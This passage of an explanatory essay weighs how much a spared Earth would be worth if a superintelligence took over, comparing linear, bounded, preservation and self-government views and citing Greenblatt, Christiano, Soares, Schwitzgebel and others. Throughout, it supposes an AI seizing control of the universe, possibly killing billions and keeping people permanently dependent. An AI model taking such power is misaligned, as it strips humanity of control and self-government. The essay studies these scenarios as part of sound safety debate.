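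Greenblatt describes these notes as low-effort and the subject as very speculative. The reader who proposed the points for stars and lives put the chance that machines would care even slightly at no more than 10–15%. Most of that estimate came from the possibility that aliens might one day pay for humans, and the reader doubted that many aliens would want humans in particular. Christiano gives about even odds that a takeover would kill billions. He thinks the most likely cause is conflict between machines, because a lead of a few days could decide which of them got most of the universe.

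*John Clark Levin's Shortform* (2026) credits Greenblatt's notes with starting a lot of interesting discussion. In *Humble Superintelligence* (2026), the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel agrees with Yudkowsky and Soares that there is a significant chance of extinction, but doesn't think it is nearly certain. He suggests that people could design a superintelligence to be humble, cautious and multilateral, and that some machines might be worthy descendants of humanity. Nobody has observed a machine with this much power, so all these estimates rest on analogies and on guesses about its motives.

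### What one planet is worth

A spared Earth could be a planet that people govern themselves, a comfortable planet that the superintelligence runs, or only a computer full of uploads. The table has rough ratings for each outcome, leaving aside what the superintelligence does elsewhere.

| View | People govern the Earth | The machine runs a comfortable Earth | Only uploads survive |
|---|---|---|---|
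| Linear | Almost as bad as extinction | Almost as bad as extinction | Almost as bad as extinction |
| Low ceiling on value | Possibly most of the value available | The same, if people flourish | The same, if uploads are conscious and flourish |
| Preservation | The Earth and its people continue | They continue, but their institutions may not | The Earth is lost, and perhaps its people too |
| Self-government | A limited loss, if nobody interferes | A severe loss | Depends on who controls the computers |

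On a linear view, the Earth would be worth no more than common-sense utopia, which is about one part in 10²² of the best feasible future. What the superintelligence did with everything else would therefore matter far more. If its galaxies were a trillionth as good as they could have been, they would be worth ten billion times as much as the Earth. If they contained a great deal of suffering, the result could be far worse than extinction.

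Soares has similar priorities. He says that what happens to the rest of the universe matters far more than whether people end up on a converted asteroid, in an alien zoo or nowhere. He thinks an amazing future would need people to grow far beyond what they are now and to share the universe with new kinds of minds, including digital people and perhaps aliens. It would also need a friendly superintelligence, he thinks, because unaided human minds would miss most of what is possible. In *Why don't you care about the values of any entities other than humans?*, Yudkowsky and Soares call it a great tragedy that AIs would not fulfil such broad values.

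On a bounded view, this outcome can be much better, depending on how many people it takes to approach the maximum value. Suppose a population achieves *n*/(*n* + 1) of the maximum, where *n* is its size divided by the size needed to reach half the maximum. If reaching half takes the hundred billion people of common-sense utopia, an Earth with ten billion equally happy people is worth 0.1/1.1, or about 0.09, of the maximum. If it takes only one billion, the same Earth is worth 10/11, or about 0.91. If good and bad have separate ceilings, misery in the superintelligence's territory could cancel all of Earth's value.

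Someone who shares Cohen's concern for existing things will care mainly about whether this Earth and its people continue. A commenter on *On Eating the Sun* expects that the great majority of people would want to keep living on Earth in their physical bodies, and that many would want children. Uploads would not satisfy the wish to keep living physically on Earth. Anyone who agrees with Nebel that distant planets are worth preserving would regret what the superintelligence did to them, but would still think it far worse to lose the Earth as well.

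This explains part of the argument over whether a takeover would kill everyone. Greenblatt says that on typical views, people should act much the same whether the risk of extinction after a takeover is 10% or 90%. That is right for someone with linear values, because a takeover loses almost everything whether or not humanity survives. On a preservation view, humanity's survival is most of what matters. Shulman argues that most people care much more about whether they and their families will be killed than about who controls the galaxies, so warnings should not overstate the risk of death. Soares suspects that people would change their minds if they thought about it longer. Matolcsi objects that anyone who would refuse his bargain because the planets could be used to do more good should stop presenting the deaths of children as the main concern.

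### Living under a machine's protection

Someone who values self-government would count permanent dependence as a loss even if everyone were comfortable. One commenter on Yudkowsky's essay argues that people would be pets at best, because their choices would no longer affect the direction of civilisation. Another doubts that a superintelligence could protect people simply by respecting their property. If a society gave dogs property rights, it would be hard to tell whether a dog had understood a sale or been cheated out of everything it owned. People who traded with a superintelligence might lose the Earth in the same way.

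A third commenter replies that it is better to be a happy pet than dead. Most people grew up under the control of much more powerful parents, and many adults today depend on others and have lives worth living. This is a strong reason to prefer dependence to extinction. But children usually take control of their own lives when they grow up. Under the machine, each generation would be as dependent as the one before, and people would have no way to remove it if it began to treat them badly.

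How much a lack of self-government matters depends on how the criteria are combined. Suppose that life on Earth scores 0.9 on each of happiness, freedom in daily life, variety and discovery, but 0.1 on self-government. Averaging the scores gives 0.74, so most of the value remains. Multiplying them gives 0.07, compared with 0.59 if self-government also scored 0.9. If a good future requires a minimum level of self-government above 0.1, this one fails regardless of its other scores.

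Matolcsi would ask the superintelligence to let people live freely for at least a billion years, and to intervene only as needed to stop them from wiping themselves out. People could then choose their own laws, cultures and families, and might lose less self-government than many have lost under human rulers. But they could not settle other stars without the superintelligence's permission, or make it keep its promise.

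Ana might end up with just as little territory if she sold nearly all her galaxies to Ben, but she would have chosen that. The people of the spared Earth would have had no say in the terms, and later generations could not renegotiate them unless the machine agreed.
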